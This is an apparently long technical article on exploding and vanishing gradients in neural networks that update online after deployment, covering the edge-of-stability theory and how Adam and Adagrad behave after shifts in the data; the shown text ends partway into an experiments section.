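# Exploding and vanishing gradients in neural networks that keep learning after deployment

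## How a deployed network keeps learning, and the ways its updates fail

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. To set them, a training program feeds the network examples, scores each output with a number called the loss (lower is better), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It gets these directions from the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Most networks are trained this way before release and then stay fixed until engineers put out a new version.

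Some networks keep learning after deployment through online updates, which change their weights as new data arrives. The gradient behind these updates can grow so large that an update wrecks the model (an exploding gradient) or shrink so far that updates do almost nothing (a vanishing gradient). Both problems are much older than today's deployed systems. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit the definitions to a 1994 paper on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by applying the same layer repeatedly. A training run that blows up before release wastes an engineer's time and computing power, but when a model in use blows up, its users can get the broken output.

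### The online loop

The plainest version of the loop comes from Sahoo, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Online Deep Learning*, who write it down for a classifier. In round *t*:

1. An input x_t arrives, for instance a description of a user and a video that the user might watch.
2. The network computes a prediction. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result.
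3. The true answer y_t arrives. In other systems the signal is a click, a reward, or something that the system works out from the prediction itself.
4. The system computes the loss L from the prediction and the signal.
5. Backpropagation computes the gradient. It starts at the loss and goes backwards through the layers, multiplying by each layer's own slopes on the way.
6. The weights of every layer change by the rule W_new = W_old − η × gradient, where η is the step size (also called the learning rate).
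7. The next input arrives, and the new weights handle it.

Sahoo and colleagues score the learner by its share of wrong predictions over all rounds. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, so each example is a fair test before it becomes training data. This method is usually called prequential or test-then-train evaluation (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*). Early mistakes count toward the score, so deep networks that learn slowly at first score worse.

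Large production systems spread the loop across machines and over time. The recommender behind *CS3* (2026) waits after displaying each item until its label is ready. It then trains on the logs in real time and sends the new weights to the serving machines at intervals. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar split at ByteDance, where one set of machines trains and another answers users. The training machines send over the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent individual users and items) about once a minute and the ordinary layer weights once a day.

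Frequent updates improve a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues simulated the loop on a week of public advertising data and measured AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50. The model scored roughly 79.4 with no further training, 79.66 with an update every five hours, and 79.80 with one every half hour. Tang, Drori and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems*, count a gain of 0.1 as very significant for YouTube's ranking model, so even these small differences are an incentive to update often.

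### Where such loops run

Four kinds of system come up most often:

- Recommenders and advertising models train on the clicks and views that their own suggestions produce.
- In test-time adaptation, a classifier adjusts itself on the unlabelled data it has to classify; the method in *Tent* (2020) does this by lowering the entropy of the predictions, which means pushing the model towards more confident answers.
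- Learning agents update from their own experience, like the robot that Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, had learn to follow a heading in a changing laboratory.
- Some language models get frequent refreshes from user feedback, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the coding company Cursor can ship a new version of its model as often as every five hours.

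These systems are online to very different degrees. Elsayed and colleagues' agents change their weights after every interaction. YouTube's model trains on its data from old to new, but in batches of about 65,000 examples sampled at random from a moving time window. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each cycle. A result from one end of this range may not hold at the other.

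### What changes after release

Before release, a training program usually shuffles a fixed dataset and goes through it many times. In a stream, the data come in order, and the network normally sees each item once. It may process them one at a time or in small batches. A batch averages the gradients of many examples, so one unusual example has little effect. Elsayed and colleagues point out that without a batch, an unusually large update isn't diluted and can dominate what the network does next.

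The data also change. Cossu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In a virtual drift, new kinds of input appear but the old answers stay correct, as when a camera first records snow. In a real drift, the right answer for the same input changes. Either kind requires the network to keep changing. Tang and colleagues write that a model trained this way "will never converge" and conclude that it needs a large step size to keep up. They also think that sudden shifts in the data make the loss surface steeper. A steeper surface reduces the largest safe step size, which conflicts with the need for a large one.

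An online model also has no held-out dataset for choosing its settings. Engineers ordinarily try several depths and step sizes and keep whichever does best on data set aside from training. Sahoo and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for a stream, so the settings have to suit data that nobody has seen. A team that trains before release can pick its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and stop, but an online model has only its latest one. A stable first month does not guarantee a stable second one. Tang and colleagues observed that the loss could diverge at any time during training.

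Users depend on the same weights that the loop changes, so a bad update can damage every later prediction until someone repairs or replaces the model. In a recommender, the damage can also get into the training data, because the logs record how people reacted to what the damaged model showed them. Tang and colleagues say that accidentally releasing a broken model leads to "catastrophic user experience". Systems with separate training and serving copies can be checked before an update reaches users. Cursor, for example, runs a set of tests on each new version before release. An agent that updates after every interaction has no time between updating and serving to run such checks.

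### How a gradient explodes or vanishes

The cause lies in step 5 of the loop, where backpropagation works out how an early layer affects the loss by multiplying together the slopes of all the layers in between. For a layer with many inputs and outputs, these slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. Pascanu and colleagues compare the product of Jacobians to a product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or grow to infinity. If each of 50 layers scales the signal by 1.1, the product is about 117, but at 0.9 per layer it is about 0.005, more than 20,000 times smaller.

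The standard measure of a gradient's size is its norm, which is its length as a vector. The norm is good for detecting exploding gradients but worse for detecting vanishing ones, because the layers nearest the output can still receive a normal signal and keep the overall norm up while the early layers have practically stopped learning. Detecting this requires computing a separate norm for each layer.

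### The names of the failures

Engineers use several terms here that overlap in conversation, and it helps to pin them down.

- An exploding gradient is a gradient norm far above its usual range. The weights are still intact at this point, and a safeguard can still shrink or drop the update.
- A vanishing gradient is one so small, in some or all layers, that the weights there barely change.
- In a weight explosion the weights themselves grow out of control, which usually means that the damage has already entered the model.
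- Loss divergence is a sudden rise in the loss. Tang and colleagues speak of micro-divergence if the loss recovers and full divergence if it does not. They worry little about the first, since a recovered model can be as good as one that never had the problem.
- A numerical crash happens when weights or losses become infinite or "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result. Computation cannot usefully go on. A fully diverged model, by contrast, may go on producing finite and worthless predictions.
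- Collapse means that the network gives the same output whatever the input.
- Slow convergence means that updates work and the loss falls, but too slowly to be of use. According to Sahoo and colleagues, a very shallow network can easily beat a deep one early in a stream for this reason.

Several of these failures can occur in one event. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Training Instability in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe a cascade in a short-video recommender at Google. A shift in the data, or an attempt to enlarge the model, produces a huge gradient, which causes a huge weight change. The inflated weights produce extreme outputs, and the loss shoots up. This explanation is plausible and fits the update rule, but their evidence for the order of events is weaker because they measured only aggregate snapshots, which they acknowledge cannot confirm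 the sequence for each episode. They do show that the parts are coupled, since a loss function less sensitive to large errors cut the gradient norm by about two thirds.

An explosion can also end in a vanishing gradient. Tang and colleagues followed one YouTube model that was healthy at around step 198,700. A hundred steps later, the gradient norm in its top shared layer had jumped. After another hundred steps, the loss had diverged, AUC was 0.5 (no better than chance), and the gradient norm was tiny. They attribute the tiny gradient to bad updates that pushed the layer's values into a region where the activation function is flat, which left the model unable to recover. The common ReLU function, for example, outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is zero and no gradient passes back through it.

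Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, saw the same spike in gradients, followed by a drop to nearly zero, in an image classifier that adapted itself to heavily corrupted photographs. The classifier ended up assigning the same class to nearly everything. An alarm triggered only by a rising loss would have missed this failure, because the classifier was minimising the entropy of its own predictions, and a model that always gives one confident answer has very low entropy. Niu and colleagues therefore restore the original weights when the loss becomes suspiciously small.

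The error on labelled data can fall even while the network's weights fail to settle. *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems* (2026) explains why in a theoretical analysis. In a network with several layers, many different settings of the weights produce identical outputs.

### Forgetting is a different problem

Continued training can also destroy a network's old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when gradients are normal in size and the loss on new data falls as it should. According to *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026), updates for the new task overwrite the internal representations of the old one, often because a step that lowers the new loss raises the old loss. Unlike divergence or collapse, which hurts performance on current data, forgetting can go unnoticed until an old kind of input returns.

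Poor results don't always mean that the network has lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored an ability that seemed lost. Cossu and colleagues also note that some forgetting is desirable after a real drift, because the old answers are now wrong.

Loss of plasticity is a declining ability to learn new things after long training on changing data, whereas forgetting is the loss of what a network has already learned. "Model collapse" often refers to the decline of generative models that train on machine-made data, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) covers. Below, "collapse" always means that a network gives the same output for every input.

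### Normalisation layers and skip connections

Most modern networks have two parts that keep signals at a workable size, one of which is the normalisation layer. It subtracts the mean of the numbers passing through it and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes the mean and deviation across a batch of examples. Layer normalisation computes them across the features of a single example, so, as *On residual network depth* (2025) notes, it does not depend on the batch size. The choice between them is often a matter of taste or convention before release, but it matters a good deal when a deployed network learns from a stream of data. Niu and colleagues found that batch statistics become unreliable when batches are small, when they mix several kinds of corruption, or when one class dominates for a while. Layer normalisation held up better in their tests, although models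 that used it could still collapse.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, show the effect on three purely linear layers. Without skips, the output is the product W₃W₂W₁x₀, which is close to zero if all three matrices shrink their input. With skips, the output is a sum of eight terms, the first of which is x₀ unchanged. The gradient likewise includes a term that passes back through all three layers unchanged.

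Skip connections are a strong remedy for vanishing and a weaker one for explosion. Borkar (2026), in *Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks*, states a theorem that skip connections always bring the growth rate per layer closer to neutral, but a simple case contradicts it. A layer that multiplies its input by 0.9 multiplies it by 1.9 with a skip connection, which is much further from the neutral value of 1. Figliolia and Millidge describe a milder form of this growth in real networks, where the running sum keeps growing with depth. In their comparison, it reached up to 120 times its size in a network they had designed to prevent this. Designers therefore usually combine skip connections with normalisation. Neither limits how far a single update can move the weights, which depends on the step size as well as the gradient.

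## Theory: when an update is too large or too small

Both the gradient and the step size can be wrong for new data. The mathematics is simple enough to work through with a calculator and is exact for very simple models. Experiments give some idea of how well it applies to real networks.

### The gradient as a product of layers

Imagine a chain of 21 layers that pass a single number from one to the next. Layer l multiplies the number it receives by its weight w_l and applies the activation function φ:

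h_l = φ(w_l × h_(l−1)), where h_0 is the input x.

If h_(l−1) changes slightly, h_l changes by that amount times φ′ × w_l, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function at the current value. Call this factor f_l. To find how the first weight affects the loss L, the chain rule multiplies the factors of all 20 layers above it:

gradient for w_1 = (slope of L at the output) × f_21 × f_20 × … × f_2 × φ′_1 × x

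The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function common in older networks, has a slope of at most 0.25. With weights of 1, the twenty factors multiply to at most 0.25^20, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, so the first layer receives almost no gradient. If each factor is 1.5 instead, the product is about 3,300.

In a real layer, each factor is a Jacobian matrix, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. If every Jacobian shrinks every direction by at least some fixed percentage, the gradient must vanish with depth. But Jacobians that stretch some directions can still produce a small gradient, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches. Vanishing gradients are therefore easier to prove than exploding ones.

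Before release, engineers choose starting weights that keep these factors near 1. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* that gradients may vanish or explode without careful initialisation and architecture. But each update moves an online model away from its starting weights, and small changes in the factors compound across the layers.

The formula also contains the input x and the slope of the loss, so larger inputs or larger prediction errors raise the gradient before any weight has changed.

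A larger step size can't fix a vanished gradient. In the sigmoid example, a step size big enough to move the first layer would be about a trillion times too big for the last layer, whose gradient is normal.

### The largest stable step

Along any one direction, the loss near the current weights looks roughly like a parabola. Take L = ½a(w − w*)², where a is the curvature and w* is the best weight. The gradient is a(w − w*), so one update with step size η gives

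w_new − w* = (1 − ηa) × (w − w*).

Everything depends on the size of ηa:

- Below 1, the weight approaches w* from one side.
- Between 1 and 2, it overshoots and lands on the other side, but closer than before.
- Above 2, it lands further away than it started. The gradient there is larger, so the next overshoot is larger still, and the error grows exponentially.

Descent on a parabola therefore diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η. With many weights, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), and each eigenvector direction behaves like its own parabola. Descent diverges if any of these curvatures exceeds 2/η, so the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. A step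 size of 0.09 multiplies the error in the steep direction by −0.8 at each update, so the error shrinks. At 0.11 the multiplier is −1.2, and after 50 updates the error in that direction is about 9,000 times its starting value, even though the other direction converges normally.

This mechanism does not require a chain of layers, so a gradient can explode even in a one-layer model. In a deep network the two mechanisms combine. For a squared loss on one example, the sharpness is roughly the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights (ignoring a term that fades as the error shrinks). That gradient contains the layer product. If the layers amplify the backward signal 3,300-fold, the sharpness rises by a factor of about 11 million, and the largest safe step size falls by the same factor.

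### A unit that breaks when its input doubles

The smallest online model is a single linear unit. It predicts w × x, receives the true answer y, and has the loss ½e², where e = wx − y is the error. The gradient is e × x, so an update changes w by −η × e × x. The prediction for the same input changes by −η × x² × e, and the new error is

e_new = (1 − ηx²) × e.

The sharpness, x², depends only on the input. With η = 0.1, an update on an input of 3 multiplies the error by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An update on an input of 6 multiplies it by 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the error changes sign and becomes 2.6 times as large. The error grows when |x| is greater than √20, about 4.5.

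Suppose the true relation is y = 2x and the unit has learned w = 2.01 from inputs of 3. Now the inputs double to 6, perhaps because someone upstream changed a unit of measurement or because a count has grown with the user base. This is only a virtual drift, since the relation has not changed, and the old weight is still almost perfect. But each update now multiplies its small error by −2.6, and after ten updates w is about 143. After just under 100 updates, w is too large for the number format that most networks use, and the model has a numerical crash.

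Dividing the step by the squared input prevents this. The update becomes

change in w = −μ × e × x / x²,

and the error after it is (1 − μ) × e for every input. With μ = 0.9, inputs of 3, 6 and 6,000 all leave a tenth of the error. Engineers call this rule normalised least mean squares, and it has long been a standard method for cancelling echoes on telephone lines. With several inputs, the divisor is the sum of their squares, and any μ between 0 and 2 is stable.

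The rule can make updates too large when inputs are very small. If x is 0.01 and noise puts the label off by 0.1, the update moves w by 9. Practical versions add a constant to the divisor to prevent this. With a constant of 1, the same example moves w by about 0.0009, and an update on an input of 6 still leaves only 12% of the error. The rule also does not protect against wrong labels. If a label is off by 1,000, the unit moves its prediction 90% of the way toward the wrong label.

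Layer normalisation before the unit would also remove the change of scale, provided it had several features to normalise. Batch normalisation would do so only if its stored means and standard deviations kept up with changes in the stream. In a deep network, the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights takes the place of x². Dividing by it bounds the overshoot only approximately, because the gradient changes as the weights change.

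### How far the limit holds for real networks

The limit predicts the start of an instability well, but it predicts what happens next much less reliably. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset for every update. In one run, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose until it reached that limit. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the parabola predicts, and after about 215 further updates the loss spiked. But the run didn't diverge. The loss started falling again, unevenly, and the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit for the rest of training. In their 2021 paper, they called this regime the edge of stability.

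Two of its other findings matter for online models. First, sharpness tends to rise on its own during training. In one image network trained with very small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Second, lowering the step size keeps sharpness below the stability limit only temporarily. When the step size was cut by a third, sharpness immediately started to climb and stopped at the new, higher limit. A team that lowers the step size to stabilize training may therefore find its model back at the limit later.

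*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why these runs don't diverge. Unlike a parabola, a real loss surface has curvature that varies from place to place. When the weights bounce between the two walls of a valley, the gradients from the two sides mostly cancel, but the remainder includes a push towards wider parts of the valley. Larger swings make this push stronger. The sharpness drops below the limit, the swings die down, and the cycle starts again.

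This self-correction requires the weights to have a flatter region to move to. The linear unit has none, because its curvature is x² whatever the weight is. A deep network falls between the two cases, since its curvature depends on both the weights and the data. Self-correction should therefore work best when the weights caused the sharpness and worst when a shift in the inputs did. This is an inference from the two cases, and the full-batch experiments don't test it because their data never change.

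Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) observed divergence in real networks in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*. They trained image, language and translation models on ordinary batches with many step sizes. Training succeeded only when the sharpness settled near or below 2/η, and in the runs that failed, the sharpness exceeded 2/η shortly before the failure. An image network without batch normalisation broke down within three updates when it started at a step size of 0.1. The same network trained normally when the step size rose to 0.1 over the first 1,000 updates, a procedure called warm-up. Warm-up moves the weights into flatter regions while the steps are still too small to cause divergence.

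Starting sharpness was a poor predictor of divergence. Some models started above the limit, became unstable and recovered, although the further above it a model started, the more likely it was to diverge. Others started below the limit and diverged anyway because their sharpness rose quickly in the first few updates, and one of these failed before update 100. A single sharpness measurement at release is therefore a weak safety check for a team about to turn on online learning.

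When online models update on small batches or single examples, full-batch sharpness is the wrong measure of stability. Suppose the linear unit receives inputs of 3 and 6 one at a time in random order, with the step size still at 0.1. The full-batch sharpness is the average of x², which stays under the limit of 20 until 41% of the inputs are 6s. But the expected squared error grows without bound once 6s exceed about 15% of the inputs. Most runs still look healthy at that point, and the few that blow up do so because several 6s happen to arrive close together. An engineer watching the average curvature would get no warning.

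Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a better quantity for neural networks, "batch sharpness", which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. In their image classifiers, batch sharpness settled at 2/η for every batch size they tried, while full-batch sharpness stopped at lower values, with the lowest for the smallest batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a formula for this gap, which grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano also saw that several unusually sharp batches in a row occasionally caused a spike in the loss, followed by recovery, so a spike can happen without a bug or a change in the data.

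Training can oscillate for two reasons that look alike on a chart. Differences between batches cause harmless noise, while curvature at the stability limit causes the other kind of oscillation. Raising the step size distinguishes them, because it only widens the noisy kind but makes the other kind jump. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes this test on a small network. Raising the step size from 0.004 to 0.0067 mid-training caused a sharp rise in the loss when it took the limit below the current batch sharpness, and training then settled near the new limit. More momentum or a smaller batch had the same effect. A service that shrinks its batches when traffic is low could therefore lower its own stability limit even if the step size stays the same.

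There is some evidence that sharpness also gradually increases when the task keeps changing. Lyle and colleagues trained one network on a changing target and gave a second one random updates of the same size. The largest curvatures grew much faster in the trained network, even when measured on new tasks.

The 2/η limit is less precise for the largest models. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) observes that large models often exceed it without becoming unstable, and that researchers have proposed several versions of it for different settings. The evidence supports using 2/η as a warning line. Training usually fails when a model stays well above it but often survives a brief crossing, and being below it today is only weak evidence that the model will be stable next week.

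### Optimisers that average past gradients

Most networks don't train with plain gradient descent. The most common optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m = β1 × m_old + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × v_old + (1 − β2) × g²

change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

The usual settings are β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels the gradient's scale, so under a steady gradient each weight moves by about η per update, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000.

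The average m covers roughly the last 10 updates, while v covers roughly the last 1,000. When the gradient suddenly grows, m rises quickly but v still mostly reflects the old, small gradients, so the ratio becomes too large.

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, work out by how much. Let the gradient be constant for a long time and then jump to k times its old value. At the nth update after the jump, the weight change in multiples of its normal size is

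[0.9^n + k(1 − 0.9^n)] / √[0.999^n + k²(1 − 0.999^n)].

For a very large jump, k cancels and leaves (1 − 0.9^n)/√(1 − 0.999^n). This is 3.2 at the first update, matching the √10 that Ellis and colleagues give. It peaks at about 6.6 near the twelfth update and is still 3.2 at the hundredth. Over those hundred updates, the weights can move more than four times as far as normal.

Plain gradient descent would do worse on the first update, since a thousandfold jump in the gradient would make its step a thousand times larger. Even a normal Adam update isn't always safe, because the bound applies to each weight separately. If a unit has 10,000 inputs of about 1 and every weight moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about 10.

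Ellis and colleagues measured how much gradients jump in practice in PPO, a reinforcement learning method that collects a batch of experience, trains on it for a while and then collects a new one. After each switch to new data, the gradient norm rose by about 29% and then fell below its earlier average. By the formula, a 29% rise makes an update at most 27% larger than normal. Their theory predicted the initial overshoot but not the quick drop that followed. The 29% is an average over all the switches in a run, so a few jumps could have been much larger.

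The proposed fix is a single line of code. Standard Adam includes a correction that compensates for its running averages starting at zero and fades as an update counter grows. Resetting the counter whenever the objective changes brings the correction back, and for a very large jump in gradient size it cancels the overshoot exactly. Agents learning ten Atari games with DQN, another reinforcement learning method, reached 65.7% of human performance with the reset and 28.8% with standard Adam. Resetting the averages to zero as well gave only 23.5%. If the gradients don't jump, the correction makes updates too small, about 15% of normal size at the twelfth update after the reset. The method also requires knowing when the objective changed, which is easy in PPO and DQN because they change objectives at fixed times, but user behaviour can shift at unknown times.

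Lyle and colleagues showed how a sudden change in the training labels can damage a network. They gave 5,000 images of handwritten digits random labels and trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorise them. They then repeatedly shuffled the labels and continued training from the same weights. With β2 = 0.999, Adam soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units became stuck at zero, and the network failed at a task that a fresh one solves perfectly. By the time a network has memorised its labels, its gradients are tiny and so is v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The gradients from the new labels are therefore huge relative to v. Setting β2 to 0.9 and adding a constant of 0.001 to v under the square root prevented the failure.

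The formula shows why the first change works. For a very large jump, with β1 at 0.9, the updates in multiples of normal are:

| β2 | Approximate memory of v, in updates | First update after the jump | Largest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Equal decay rates remove the overshoot, and not only for single jumps. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* that v is at least m² for every possible sequence of gradients if and only if β1 = β2. In that case m/√v never exceeds 1, so no weight moves by more than η in one update (leaving aside the start-up correction). The paper also notes that recent large training runs have moved towards closer rates, such as 0.9 and 0.95.

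A shorter memory makes v a noisier estimate, which can hurt training. In *Adafactor*, Shazeer and Stern (2018) trained translation models without momentum (β1 = 0) and scored them with BLEU, where higher is better. Without warm-up, β2 = 0.9 scored 15.6, while β2 = 0.999 failed completely, scoring 0.1. With warm-up, β2 = 0.999 did better, scoring 25.6 against 18.4 for β2 = 0.9. Ellis and colleagues also tried equal rates on 55 Atari games and saw no improvement over standard Adam. Equal rates seem like a good precaution when a model is likely to face sudden shifts, but they don't improve learning everywhere.

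Raising the constant also brings back the vanishing gradient. Adam compensates for small gradients by dividing by their size, but a constant of 0.001 under the square root keeps the divisor from falling below about 0.03. A weight whose gradient is steady at 10⁻⁶ then gets updates some 30,000 times smaller than normal, whereas with the tiny original constant they would be almost normal in size. In a deep network with small gradients in its early layers, the setting that prevents the explosion could also stop those layers from learning.

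### Spikes without any change in the data

Adam can also become unstable even when the loss function stays the same. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows this on the loss ½θ². As θ approaches the minimum, the gradient shrinks, v shrinks after it, and the effective step η/√v grows. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) gives the stability limit for Adam with β1 = 0.9 as a sharpness of 38/η, measured on the loss after Adam's rescaling. In Bai and colleagues' runs, the loss spiked whenever the effective step reached about 38, whatever the value of η.

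In one run with β2 = 0.99, the effective step crossed the limit at step 782. The gradient began to grow, but v kept falling until step 845 because the old values still outweighed the new ones. After that, v rose, the effective step shrank and the loss recovered. With much shorter memories (β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5), the spikes became small oscillations. Bai and colleagues also prove, for the same simple loss, that a gradually decaying step size can't guarantee stability when β2 is close enough to 1. In a language model of 187 million parameters, lowering β2 made spikes rarer.

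This suggests that a long quiet period is itself a risk for an online model. While the data are stable and the model fits them well, v decays and the effective step rises, so the model is most sensitive to a shift in the data after such a period. Bai and colleagues didn't test this on a stream, but it follows from their mechanism and matches what happened to Lyle's network after it had memorised its labels.

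The slow average probably doesn't fully explain instability in very large models. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) studied Meta language models of 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The two smaller models had no explosive divergence, the 65-billion model was moderately unstable, and the largest had prominent spikes. All four used β2 = 0.95, at which a sudden jump overshoots by only about 10%. They propose that successive gradients become correlated, which makes the update large and points it in a direction unrelated to the one that reduces the loss. They attribute the problem to Adam because every large run had used it, and say a comparison with another optimiser is still needed.

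They also report that engineers training an earlier language model at Google dealt with spikes by going back about 100 steps and skipping a few hundred batches. When the engineers later fed the skipped data to the model, no spike occurred. The data had caused spikes only in combination with the state of the model at that moment.

### Adagrad and the opposite failure

Adagrad is an older optimiser that, as Shazeer and Stern note, sums the squared gradients where Adam averages them:

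change in weight = −η × g / √(sum of all past g², including the current one)

Adagrad's sum of squared gradients never falls, so the multiplier on each gradient never grows. Since the sum includes the current gradient, no weight can move by more than η in one update. If the gradient has been 1 for a million updates and jumps to 100, the update becomes about 100 times larger but is still only about a tenth of η. A large gradient stays in the sum permanently, so Adagrad can't overshoot in the way that Adam does.

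But Adagrad also can't speed up again, because its sum of squared gradients never shrinks. Suppose η is 0.01 and a weight needs to move by 1 under a steady gradient of 1. A fresh Adagrad model takes about 2,500 updates, while one that has already processed a million such gradients takes about 102,500. The gradient is the same size in both cases, so a monitor that tracks only gradient norms would miss the slowdown. A single outlier can cause the same slowdown, since one gradient of 1,000 adds as much to the sum as a million gradients of 1.

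Adam and Adagrad therefore fail in opposite ways on a long stream. If v has a long memory, Adam can make too large an update when the data shift after a period of small gradients. Adagrad's effective learning rate keeps shrinking, so it adapts more and more slowly, which matters most when the data really drift.

### What adaptive control can prove

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts itself while it runs a machine. Some controllers contain a neural network that learns online what the engineers' model of the machine leaves out, such as friction in a robot's joint. The field has proofs of stability for networks that update while in use.

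A simple case shows how they work. The state z of a machine changes at the rate f(z) + u, where u is the control signal and f is unknown. The network estimates f as a weighted sum of fixed features, ŵ · φ(z). The controller subtracts this estimate and also pushes the state back towards its target path with strength k times the tracking error e. The weights change at the rate γ × φ(z) × e, where γ plays the part of the step size. Now define

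V = ½e² + |ŵ − w*|² / (2γ),

which combines the tracking error with the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones, w*. When one works out how V changes over time, the update rule makes every term with the unknown weight error cancel. What remains is −k × e² plus e times the error that even the ideal network would make. If that last error is at most b, V must fall whenever e is larger than b/k. With b = 0.5 and k = 10, the machine ends up tracking its path to within about 0.05.

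Inside that narrow band, V may rise again and the weights can drift. Designers therefore add a weak pull that draws the weights towards zero, or a hard cap on their size. They can then prove that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded and end up within a region whose size they can calculate. Control engineers call this uniform ultimate boundedness.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

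- Some fixed set of weights approximates f to within b over a limited range of states, and the state stays within that range.
- The engineers know how the control signal acts on the machine, at least which way it pushes.
- Updates are continuous, or frequent enough to count as such. With separate steps, the limit of 2/η comes back, and the usual solution is to divide by the size of the features, as in normalised least mean squares.
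- The network is linear in the weights that change. Proofs that cover all the layers of a deep network need further approximations and further bounds.

Even then, the proof guarantees only that the system stays within bounds. The weights may stay far from the ideal ones unless the inputs are varied enough, and the network may have learned f badly in regions that the machine rarely visits. Most of the proof also doesn't transfer to a recommender, because no controller pulls users back to a target path and the ideal weights change after a real drift. The assumptions are much more plausible for robots, as long as the machine stays within the conditions its designers planned for.

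### What theory cannot show

The main gap is that the stability limit describes descent on one fixed loss, while the loss changes slightly with each update in a stream. The edge-of-stability experiments all used fixed datasets. They show that networks often recover after crossing the limit, but they don't measure how often a network recovers if the data shift again halfway through.

The formulas also take the size of the shock as given. Adam's response to a tenfold jump in the gradient is easy to calculate, but no calculation shows how often such jumps occur in a month of clicks. The 29% that Ellis and colleagues measured comes from agents playing one game, so we can infer very little from it about a video service on the day of a major news event.

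The relevant quantities are also hard to measure in a large model. Bai and colleagues found that the curvature along the gradient predicts spikes better than the sharpness does, but they mostly tracked these quantities with full-batch gradients, and they describe this tracking as computationally demanding for models much larger than 200 million parameters. Their formal proofs cover only the one-dimensional parabola. They say that the shape of the loss surface and the lag in Adam's averages probably act together in realistic networks, and that separating the two remains an open problem.

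Theory also can't yet identify which spikes matter. Bai and colleagues sort the spikes they saw in language models into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic ones, but no one can reliably tell these types apart. A rule that suppresses every spike might also remove some that are harmless or even helpful. When a model is serving users, the harm from a spike depends on how many people receive the model's output before it recovers, and none of these equations include that number.

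## Experiments on labelled streams: depth and layer-wise weighting

In a labelled stream, the true answer arrives soon after each prediction, so researchers can count a network's mistakes exactly. In 2017, Sahoo and colleagues used such streams to find out how deep a network can be when it sees each example only once. They also proposed Hedge Backpropagation, a remedy for networks that turn out to be too deep. Much of the later work on the problem extends this method or competes with it. The 2018 conference version of the paper has slightly different numbers and adds standard deviations.

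### What depth costs in a single pass

The six streams held 4.5 to 5 million examples each. Higgs and Susy come from simulated particle collisions, and the task is to tell collisions that produce a certain kind of particle from background noise. Infinite MNIST consists of variations on handwritten digits. The other three are synthetic, with labels from a randomly initialised network. In two of these, the labelling network changes partway through, which is real concept drift. Every hidden layer had 100 ReLU units, and the plain networks took one gradient step per example with a step size of 0.01. Sahoo and colleagues chose that step size because it gave the plain networks their lowest final error. On a live stream, nobody could know the best value in advance.

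On Higgs, Sahoo and colleagues found these error rates (in %) for plain networks at different stages of the stream:

| Layers | First 0.5% | 10–15% | 60–80% | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.84 | 27.97 | 26.68 | 27.24 |
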